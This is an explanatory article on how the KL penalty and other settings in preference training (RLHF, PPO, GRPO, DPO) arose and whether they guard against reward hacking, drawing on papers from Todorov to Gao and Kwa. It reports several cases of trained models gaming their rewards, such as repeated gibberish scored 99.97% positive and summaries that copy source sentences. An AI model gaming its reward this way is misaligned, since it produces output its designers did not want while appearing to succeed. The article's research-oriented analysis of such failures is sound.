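# How default settings in alignment training came to be justified as safeguards

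## Preference training and the settings it depends on

Preference training adjusts a language model so that it gives the kind of answers people want. Developers start from a model that can already continue text, collect human judgments of its answers, and use those judgments to make the preferred answers more likely. The most common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly used a related method that replaces the human judgments with automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

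Each preference training run depends on settings chosen before it starts. They include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the model against which that drift is measured, the randomness with which the model writes its practice answers, and how the scores for those answers are rescaled. Engineers adopted some of these settings to keep training stable, make runs comparable or save money, and people later described them as protections against bad behaviour. For other settings, protection was a reason from the start. Telling the two groups apart takes some knowledge of what the settings do during training.

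### From text prediction to reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This gives the model broad knowledge (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*), but it does not make the model do what a user asks. For example, a pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may just continue with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2026, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

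The usual remedy has three stages. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the version that later recipes built on, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample prompts. The team then trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, to predict those answers token by token, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, has the same objective as pretraining but uses different text.

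Demonstrations are slow to write, and recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, so the next stage collects comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Rankings also avoid a problem reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). In early experiments at OpenAI, people struggled to give consistent scores when asked for an absolute number.

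A reward model turns the comparisons into scores. It is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of token probabilities. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the predicted chance that the labeler prefers A is 73%, and a 2-point gap raises it to 88%. Training fits the reward model to the recorded preferences by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. The scores are also learned from noisy data, since the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

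In the last stage, the model generates answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. People don't write or rank any answers at this stage. The model is now usually called the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

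The policy optimises whatever the score measures. Ziegler's team saw this when they trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 84% of the time on news articles and 96% on Reddit posts, but the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The team suspected that some labelers, told to punish inaccuracy, had used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Reward hacking is the usual term for a policy scoring well on the training reward in ways its designers did not want. Most claims that training settings act as safeguards are about this failure.

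Some tasks have verifiable rewards, which a program can compute without a reward model. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short program can extract the final answer and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the prompt asks for a Fibonacci function, the program can run the model's code on inputs with known outputs. Verifiable rewards dominate the training of "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Lambert considers models in these domains robust enough to over-optimization that most developers add no reward model. A checker can still miss errors, since a function may pass three unit tests and be wrong on a fourth input.

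### Three algorithms

The names of three algorithms recur in everything written about these settings.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates an advantage for each token, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. A separate network, the value function, predicts the expected outcome. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others, but it stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved in the desired direction by more than a small factor since the batch was generated.

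GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, drops the value function, which saves the memory that an extra network would occupy. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the rest of the group. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it to train models on mathematics.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model or fresh samples. It raises the probability of the chosen response against the rejected one, with both measured relative to a reference model. Assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO has the same mathematical target as reinforcement learning with a reward model.

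The penalty for drift measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference. PPO's limit on each update is easy to confuse with this penalty, but it compares the policy with itself a few gradient steps earlier. A policy can stay within the limit at every update and still end up very far from where training began, because small changes add up.

### Where the settings act in one training step

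A single step of reinforcement learning on a language model goes roughly as follows.

1. The policy generates one or more responses to a prompt. For each position the network outputs a raw number per token, a logit, and the sampling temperature divides all the logits before they become probabilities. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the likelier one rises to 0.99, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.75.
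2. The reward model or the checker scores each response. Reward normalization then shifts or rescales the scores. Ziegler and colleagues gave their reward model mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the starting model, Ouyang and colleagues only shifted theirs so that the human demonstrations averaged 0, and GRPO normalizes within each group.
3. The reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, computes how probable it would have found the same responses. The gap between the policy's log-probability and the reference's serves as an estimate of drift. The trainer multiplies it by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the reward, or, in GRPO, puts the penalty directly into the loss.
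4. The algorithm turns the outcome into advantages and updates the policy. The reward model and the reference stay as they were.

A PPO run keeps up to four large networks going at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value function. Developers may want to remove one simply to save compute and memory, without any theory about safety.

The settings also affect one another. Ziegler's team wanted a temperature below 1 "to improve sample quality", so they divided the starting model's logits by the temperature once and used the result as the new starting model. Their choice of temperature therefore also changed the reference model.

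### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, the whole procedure tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here y is a response, E[r(y)] is the average reward over responses that the policy generates, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) · log(policy(y) / reference(y)), summed over all responses y

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Because the divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalty is large when the policy often gives responses that were rare under the reference, and small when it only stops giving some of the reference's usual responses. Ziegler and colleagues allowed a divergence of 10 nats for a model trained to write cheerful continuations of stories, each only 24 tokens long. At 10 nats, the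 policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference.

The objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

policy*(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and Lambert and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) both give versions of it. Divide the objective by −β, so that the task becomes to minimise the average of log(policy(y)/reference(y)) − r(y)/β. Write r(y)/β as log exp(r(y)/β) and move it into the denominator of the fraction. Then divide that denominator by Z, which turns it into a proper probability distribution, and subtract log Z to compensate. What remains is KL(policy ‖ policy*) − log Z. The term log Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are equal.

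Lambert calls this solution the "reward-tilted reference" in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference and rewards of 0 and 1. The first response keeps its weight of 0.9, since exp(0) = 1, and the second has a weight of 0.1 · exp(1/β). Dividing each weight by the sum of the two gives the solution's probabilities.

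| β | exp(1/β) | Probability of the second response | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the low-reward response about three-quarters of the time. At β = 0.1, it almost never does, and the drift is very close to the largest possible value in this example, log 10, or about 2.30 nats. The penalty is still in the objective, but it no longer restrains the policy. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that a run "used a KL penalty" unless they also know β.

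β is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Only the ratio r/β enters the solution, so multiplying every reward by 10 at β = 1 gives the same policy as the bottom row. A team that rescales its rewards therefore changes the strength of its KL penalty, even if it doesn't intend to. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, because Z absorbs the constant.

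The reference matters just as much, because each response's weight is multiplied by its reference probability. If the reference had given the two responses equal probability, the second would reach 0.73 at β = 1 instead of 0.23. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero for any reward. But with a reference probability of one in a thousand, the second response would still reach about 0.96 at β = 0.1.

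The formula would give the same numbers in the table whether the second response was a correct answer that the reference model rarely produces or a trick that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The penalty therefore holds back both improvement and exploitation, and experiments are needed to tell whether it holds back one more than the other.

Real training also stops short of the optimum. Ziegler's team could estimate the best achievable reward in one controlled task, where a known classifier replaced the human. Their policies were still clearly below that reward after two million sampled continuations, the number used in their main experiments, and longer training closed most of the gap. Claims based on the formula describe the policy that training approaches, which a given run may not reach.

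### Reasons at adoption and reasons in hindsight

A convenience default is a setting that people adopted because it was stable, took little compute, made results comparable or was inherited from earlier work, without testing any safety claim for it. For example, Ziegler's team found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, the team therefore let β vary automatically to reach a chosen KL, which they could justify without a theory of misbehaviour.

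A principled safeguard is a setting that its proponents say prevents a named failure, for a stated reason that a test could contradict. For example, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they added the KL penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", and researchers can measure whether the penalty reduces overoptimization.

An after-the-fact justification is a reason first given for a setting that is already in use. The term describes the order of events and doesn't imply criticism. A setting can start as a convenient default, gain a justification years later, and then prove to be a real safeguard when tested, or it can fail the test and stay in the training recipe.

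For any setting, then, there are four things to find out:

- What reason did the people who adopted it give at the time?
- What reason did anyone add later?
- What test did anyone make of either reason?
- What did the test show?

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) showed that training with the penalty amounts to updating a prior belief (the reference) on evidence (the reward), which gives the tilted distribution above. Ziegler and colleagues had used the penalty and written down the same optimum three years earlier. The equivalence is a theorem, so it holds regardless of when it was shown. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) goes further and treats this picture as an explanation of where the penalty term originates. The derivation is sound, but it is doubtful as history because Ziegler and colleagues listed different purposes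 in 2019, including keeping the policy in the range where the reward model is still valid.

A protective purpose written down on the day a team adopted a setting shows what the team hoped for, but the setting may not provide that protection. The KL penalty has had a protective purpose since its early use on language models, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives several arguments in its favour. Even so, the paper acknowledges that in practice the penalty often changes little compared with stopping the run once the policy has drifted a set distance.

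## Where the KL penalty came from and what it was for

The KL penalty is older than preference training. In the 2000s, researchers in control theory, the study of how best to steer a system over time, used the same mathematical term because it made hard problems solvable. By 2017, researchers working on a neural network that composed melodies were using it for a second reason: they didn't trust the reward. OpenAI's researchers adopted it for language models in 2019 and gave three purposes for it. The interpretation of the penalty as Bayesian inference followed in 2022.

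### A cost that made control problems solvable

A standard control problem has a set of states, actions that change the probabilities of moving between them, and a cost for each state and action. The best actions come from the Bellman equation, which sets the cost of being in a state equal to the lowest possible sum of the immediate cost and the expected future cost. Finding that minimum requires a search over actions at every state, so the equation usually has no simple solution.

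Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, changed the problem until it had one. In this version the system has an uncontrolled behaviour, the transition probabilities p(i→j) that apply when nobody intervenes. The controller can rescale those probabilities freely, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the rescaled probabilities and the original ones. Let q(i) be the cost of state i, and v(i) the lowest expected total cost from there on. The search over actions then has an exact answer:

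v(i) = q(i) − log Σ p(i→j) · exp(−v(j)), summed over the next states j

Substituting z(i) = exp(−v(i)) turns this into z(i) = exp(−q(i)) · Σ p(i→j) · z(j), which is linear in z and so solvable with ordinary linear algebra.

Todorov was looking for "more tractable problem formulations". In one application, finding the shortest paths through a graph, the KL cost distorted the answer, so Todorov had to make the cost per step large enough to far outweigh it. With a step cost of 50, the rounded path lengths on a test grid matched the exact ones.

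Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the same cost to whole trajectories. The best distribution over trajectories is then

uncontrolled(trajectory) · exp(−cost of trajectory) / Z

This is the tilted reference of the previous section, with a negative cost in place of the reward and β equal to 1. They concluded that the control problem "is identical to" a probabilistic inference problem, so they could borrow approximation methods from statistics. One test was stacking blocks by moving one at a time. Exact computation for four blocks on six positions took about 15 gigabytes of memory, while an approximate method worked for 40 blocks on eight positions.

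The uncontrolled behaviour in the block problem was a random legal move. Beyond ruling out impossible moves, it gave no information about what a good plan looks like, so nobody had a reason to stay close to it for its own sake. Preference training today uses the formula from KL control, but the argument for staying close to the reference came from elsewhere.

### Melodies, molecules and rewards that people did not trust

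Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. They had trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, but its melodies wandered, and about 63% of the notes were in excessively repeated passages. The team wanted to correct this by using reinforcement learning with rules from music theory, such as staying in key, resolving large leaps and repeating a motif. They considered these rules an incomplete measure of good music, so they didn't want the network to lose what it had learned from real songs.

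They therefore kept a frozen copy of the trained network as the reference and maximised

E[r(y)]/c − KL(policy ‖ reference)

Multiplying every term by c gives the objective now used for language models, where c is called β. The melody experiments used c = 0.5.

Their stated reasons already include the one that later authors would treat as the penalty's main purpose. They wrote that "often the hand-crafted rewards cannot be fully trusted". They were also wary of the data, which can contain biases, and they saw the method as a way to combine two imperfect guides. Greater variety in the output was, in their words, a by-product. A short piece of algebra shows where the variety comes from:

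−KL(policy ‖ reference) = H(policy) + E[log reference(y)]

H(policy) is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The other term is high when the policy's responses are likely under the reference. Without the entropy term, the best policy would always give the single response with the highest combined score.

The frozen, pretrained reference was a deliberate choice. Earlier teams that trained text generators on rewards had also started from a pretrained model, but they let reinforcement learning overwrite it. Jaques and colleagues adapted two earlier KL control methods. One measured the policy's drift from its own previous version, and the other measured drift from a uniform distribution.

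In the music experiments, excessive repetition fell from 63% of notes to below 0.1% in all three variants of the method. Across 192 pairwise ratings, listeners significantly preferred each variant's melodies to the original network's. These results support combining the rules with the reference, but they are weak evidence for the penalty itself, because listeners never heard a network trained on the rules alone. The team did train such a network, and its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the reference, roughly what random choice among the 38 possible notes would give. The penalised networks stayed closer to the reference, as expected, since training partly rewarded them for closeness. One variant left out the entropy term during training, and listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those of the best variant that included it, though the team still sampled from it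 with some randomness.

The other application was generating drug-like molecules, written as strings of characters, and here the reward did turn out to be untrustworthy. The network could score well by producing the one-letter molecule "N" or an unrealistic chain of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues fixed this by adding penalties to the reward for strings shorter than any in the training data and for longer runs of carbon. They don't report how strong the KL penalty was in the runs that produced these molecules.

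Even with the patched reward, the network favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average score on one measure of drug-likeness dropped from 0.68 to 0.42. The paper's explanation is partly that carbon was already very likely under the reference. A penalty for drift does little to discourage a way of exploiting the reward that the reference already produces often. The paper gave distrust of the reward as a reason for the penalty, but the penalty could not have protected against this failure.

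### Three purposes in 2019, two in 2020

Ziegler and colleagues credited *Sequence Tutor*, and a 2019 follow-up on dialogue, as the models for their own penalty. They wrote that the term had several purposes:

- It acts as an entropy bonus.
- It stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model had learned from the starting model's responses, so its scores for very different text were guesses.
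- In the story-continuation tasks, it is part of the task itself. Labelers judged only whether a continuation was happy or descriptive, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

They also trained a policy without the penalty, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. It gave the same continuation for every prompt they printed, including the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. When they replaced the penalty with a plain entropy bonus, the output was more varied but still gibberish, and it got the same score. In terms of the algebra above, the bonus restores H(policy) but leaves out the pull towards text that is likely under the reference, which evidently kept the writing readable. The experiment can't separate coherence from reward validity, because the gibberish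 is both incoherent and far from the Amazon reviews on which the team had trained the classifier.

A coding error showed that keeping a model's text coherent gives only limited protection. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but it also reversed the sign of the KL term, so training still favoured natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce only such text, however innocent the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They remarked that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The penalty had kept the text fluent, as intended, which made the output worse.

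In addition to using the penalty, they tried to keep the reward model valid by collecting new labels as the policy changed and retraining the reward model on them. For news summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained this way 65% of the time over one trained with labels collected only at the start, but in the story tasks the new labels made no difference.

A year later, many of the same researchers trained a better summariser. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists two purposes for the penalty. The penalty rewards variety, as an entropy bonus would, so the policy keeps trying different summaries instead of settling on one kind. It also "ensures" that the policy doesn't learn to produce outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training.

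Coherence is no longer on the list, probably because the penalty was no longer needed to define the task. These labelers chose the better summary overall, so an incoherent one would lose the comparison, and the policy started from a model already trained on human-written summaries. The word "ensures" is harder to defend. When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies at a range of β values, those that had optimised the reward model hardest wrote worse summaries by the labelers' judgment, so any assurance depends on β.

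In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues gave only one purpose for the KL penalty in InstructGPT, which was to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. Lambert's lecture on regularization, *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, introduces it even more briefly, as a penalty for drifting from the reference model, without giving its purpose. Over-optimization is the reason that survived best, while the short explanations mostly stopped mentioning variety and coherence.

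When the reward is an automatic check for a correct final answer, the KL penalty may still help preserve variety and readable prose, which the check doesn't reward. Someone who knows only the surviving reason for the penalty, that it keeps the policy within the reward model's valid range, might miss this, because an automatic check involves no reward model.

### The controller that adjusted β

To make runs with different random seeds comparable, Ziegler and colleagues sometimes set a target distance and let β vary. After each measurement of the KL divergence, they computed a relative error and limited it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2:

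e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

They then multiplied β by a factor close to 1:

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The 0.1 is the gain, which sets how strongly β responds to an error. With a target of 10 nats, the rule works as follows.

| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | After clipping | Change in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −2% |
| 9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | none |
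| 11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +1% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +2% |

Because of the clip, a single bad measurement can't change β by more than 2%, and doubling β takes at least 35 updates. That is still fast compared with a full run on the story tasks, which has about 1,950 batches (two million samples in batches of 1,024).

A fixed β sets the price of drift and leaves the distance open, whereas the controller sets the distance and leaves the price open. It therefore pushes in both directions. A policy that has moved only 5 nats from the reference has its penalty lowered, step by step, until it moves further. A device meant purely for protection would have no reason to do that. That bears out its place among the convenience defaults, even though the penalty that it adjusts had protective purposes. (It also cancels out the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by 10 just leads it to a β ten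 times larger.)

Ziegler and colleagues reported their KL settings without arguing for them. The target for happy continuations was 10 nats, or about 0.4 nats per token, and the target for descriptive ones was 6 nats, or 0.25 per token. For summaries, the team used a fixed β of 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. Scores were normalized to a standard deviation of 1, so a reward gain of one standard deviation offset the penalty for 10 nats of drift at β = 0.1 and about 33 nats at β = 0.03.

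Stiennon and colleagues dropped the target and described the penalty with an ordinary coefficient, which they varied between runs when they wanted policies optimized by different amounts. A single fixed β is simpler and became the usual form, but it brings back the problem that the controller solved.

### The Bayesian reading

The penalty was standard by 2022, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that its motivation was "not widely understood". They proposed a new motivation, which starts from what happens when the penalty's weight, β, is zero.

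Without the KL penalty, the objective is just the average reward. If one response has the highest reward, the best possible policy gives that response every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking. Even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, the best response would still take all the probability. In their view, the objective itself is wrong for a language model, which should represent a range of good text.

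The argument that maximizing reward alone makes a policy collapse onto one response does not hold when several responses tie for the highest reward. Any policy that puts all its probability on the tied responses is then optimal, whether it spreads that probability evenly or always gives the same response. Ties are rare with a reward model that outputs real numbers, but normal with a check that returns 1 for every correct answer.

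Adding the penalty changes the optimum to the tilted reference. In Bayesian terms, the reference is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Suppose the reference gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1. Readers accept A half the time and B always, and the reward is the logarithm of the chance of acceptance. Bayes' rule gives A a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and B a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which normalise to 82% and 18%. The KL-penalised optimum at β = 1 is the same distribution, and sampling from the reference and discarding whatever a reader rejects also produces it.

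At β = 0.1, the formula raises each chance of acceptance to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers all had to accept the response, and B's share rises to 99%. As β approaches zero, the number of readers grows without limit and the posterior approaches the collapsed policy. Every run with a small β is therefore already partway towards collapse. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how many readers there should be, and Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

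They prefer this view to ordinary reinforcement learning for two reasons. First, maximising reward without a divergence term leads to degenerate text. Second, generative distributional control, which moves the model towards a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to the usual recipe. They infer that the recipe succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. This is decent evidence that a good target distribution is sufficient, but it doesn't show that an explicit KL penalty is necessary, because the comparison leaves out other ways of limiting drift, such as stopping early.

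Another benefit is that developers can distinguish choosing a bad target distribution from failing to reach a good one. For instance, someone who wants a model that never swears can first define the target as the reference distribution with all swearing removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up, then decide whether to reach it by training or by filtering outputs.

Korbak and colleagues also note that their view did not yet explain a finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula does predict this in one simple case. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the tilted distribution has an average reward higher by s²/β and a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain equals s · √(2 · KL). But that result describes optimal policies at different values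 of β, and a policy partway through a single run need not be optimal for any β.

### Hack or principle

Alignment researchers who discussed the argument disagreed about whether anyone should want the posterior. The main objection was that collapse onto the best answer is often the right outcome. A model asked for the shortest route through a maze should give that route, not spread its probability over the ten shortest. If people want variety, they can reward it directly. On this view, closeness to web text is a stand-in for an objective that nobody has written down yet, and the penalty is a hack that keeps optimization well behaved in the meantime.

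Korbak and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Even in translation, where one good answer might seem enough, developers can measure a model's uncertainty if it keeps a full distribution over outputs. The most likely output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution can improve on it.

The stronger reply from defenders of the Bayesian view was that the reward will never be perfect. Web text already contains much human knowledge and many human values. A reward model that only has to adjust the distribution of that text can be wrong about most strange text without doing harm. And if the aim is a model that predicts the world well, the right result is the original predictor conditioned on some property.

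Critics also objected on practical grounds. They expected that any method that raises reward while limiting how fast the policy changes would do about as well, and that a carefully tuned PPO could manage with no KL penalty in the reward at all. Defenders answered that early stopping and PPO's limit on each update are implicit KL penalties, and so also count as updating a prior. But PPO's limit does not apply to the total drift, and stopping early does not necessarily leave the policy at the posterior. If such methods work equally well, then the benefit comes from keeping drift small, and the exact Bayesian target matters less.

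Most of this dispute is about how far to trust the reward. The posterior gives up some quality for variety if the reward is perfect, but if the reward is flawed, the prior protects against the flaws, provided that the reference model doesn't share them. When pressed on why anyone should want the posterior, its defenders gave essentially the same reason that Jaques and colleagues had given in their 2017 work on melodies.

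Distrust of the reward was therefore an original reason for the penalty. It motivated the penalty's first use to keep a sequence generator close to a frozen pretrained copy, and its later use by Ziegler and colleagues on a large language model. Maintaining entropy and coherence are just as old as purposes in preference training, though later authors mention them less. Todorov chose the KL cost for its tractability, but that played almost no part here, because PPO doesn't use the exact solution and Ziegler and colleagues used it only to evaluate their trained policies.

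The Bayesian account justified the KL penalty after the fact, using older mathematics. Kappen and colleagues had proved the equivalence with inference for control problems in 2009, and *Sequence Tutor* had already called its frozen network a "prior policy". The claim that this equivalence is why a language model should have the penalty came in 2022. The theorem holds for any reference and any positive β, including combinations that provide no protection.

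## Whether the KL penalty prevents reward hacking

Today, most people who give a reason for the KL penalty say it reduces over-optimization of the reward. To test this, researchers can train one policy with the penalty and one without, then score both with a gold reward, which is more trustworthy than the reward used in training. Two OpenAI teams made such comparisons in 2022. One got poor results without the penalty. The other found that the penalty made no difference to the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model, and switched it off for the rest of its experiments.

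### Two results from 2022

The first comparison is in an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which reports results for InstructGPT policies trained with different values of β, the weight on the KL penalty. Labelers rated the answers from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty mattered even though the training also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, which pulls a policy back towards its earlier behaviour.

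The result at β = 2 is poor because the policy hardly moves from its starting point. In the tilted formula, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's relative weight by exp(1/β), which is only 1.65 at β = 2. The poor result at β = 0 is consistent with over-optimization, but ratings alone can't show whether the policy exploited the reward model or got worse for some other reason.

Human ratings are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. In this design, any disagreement between the two scores counts as an error by the proxy.

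As training went on, the gold reward typically rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward fitted a simple curve:

gain in gold reward = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

Here a and b are constants for a given reward model and policy. The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at log d = a/b − 1, and falls back to zero at log d = a/b. Between those two points, d grows by a factor of e, so the KL grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. According to the fitted curve, a policy that drifts to 7.4 times the KL at the peak is no better than it was before training.

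Gao and colleagues then tested the penalty by training a policy at several values of β, using 1.2 billion parameters each for the policy and the proxy. When they plotted gold reward against KL, all the runs fell on the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle earlier on the curve but didn't raise it, so they called the effect "akin to early stopping".

The penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL, probably because training under it favours changes that raise the proxy score most per nat of drift. Those changes brought no extra gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. That is why the team set β to zero in all its other experiments. Because of the wider gap, a developer who sees only the proxy score would think the penalised policy was better than an equally good unpenalised one.

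Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. Every run also kept PPO's limit on each update, which slows drift from the starting model as the KL penalty does, so even the runs without a KL penalty (β = 0) were restrained. This limit seemed to lead to less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

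Both findings can hold, because the InstructGPT team compared policies at the end of training, where the penalty looks valuable if the runs are long. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL, where it looks useless. Suppose the gold reward peaks at 10 nats of KL and the whole gain is gone by 74. A run without a penalty that ends at 74 nats loses the gain, while a run that the penalty halts near 10 nats keeps it. Stopping the run without a penalty at 10 nats would also keep it.

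The KL penalty's practical value depends on whether developers know where to stop. Both finding that point and choosing β require measuring the gold reward. The InstructGPT team, for example, settled on a β of 0.01 to 0.02 by having people rate the results. A good β may save effort by carrying over to later runs with a similar reward model. With a new reward model, nobody knows in advance how far the policy can drift before the reward model's errors outweigh any improvement. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies reached a higher gold reward when the proxy reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons.

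"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also found that a KL distance that is safe for one optimization method may not be safe for another. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the proxy reward model picks the one it scores highest. The resulting KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization and over-optimization, so the paper concluded that KL is a poor way to compare different methods.

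### What can be proved

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good outcome when the reward contains errors. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They wrote the training reward as U = V + X, where V is what people want and X is the error. The answer depends on how quickly very high scores become rare among the reference model's responses.

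A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−st) for every positive s. A power law such as 1/t² is heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any positive ε, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

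The proof constructs such a policy by scaling up the probability of all responses that score above a high threshold t until they total c/t, for some constant c, and scaling down the rest. The average reward rises by at least about c, since a probability of c/t multiplies scores greater than t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q), where q is the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

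For example, suppose a response from the reference scores above t with probability 1/t², for any t of at least 1. The average score is then 2, and responses that score above t have an average score of 2t. Raising their total probability to 10/t adds about (10/t) · 2t = 20 to the average.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, reference | Probability above t, new policy | Rise in average reward | KL (nats) |
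|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 20.0 | 0.00015 |

A larger β doesn't solve this. At β = 100, which is 5,000 times the InstructGPT default, the penalty takes away about 1 point of the 20-point gain in the second row and 0.015 points in the third.

The policy in the second row behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time. If the extreme scores come from the error X rather than real quality, its responses are on average no better than the reference's, even though its training reward is ten times higher. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" means only that optimization has brought no real benefit, and the high-scoring responses could be harmless nonsense.

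This cannot happen when the reward has light tails. If the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its average can rise by at most √(2 · KL), which is 0.15 points at the KL in the second row and 0.017 points at the KL in the third.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the true quality of the optimal policy grows without bound as β approaches zero. The likely reason is that the weight in the tilted formula, exp((V + X)/β), splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), and because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. For example, if V and X are normal with variances of 1 and 3, the optimal policy at β = 1 gains 1 point of quality and 3 points of error, at a KL of 2 nats. Quality still rises in this case, even though three-quarters of the apparent improvement is false.

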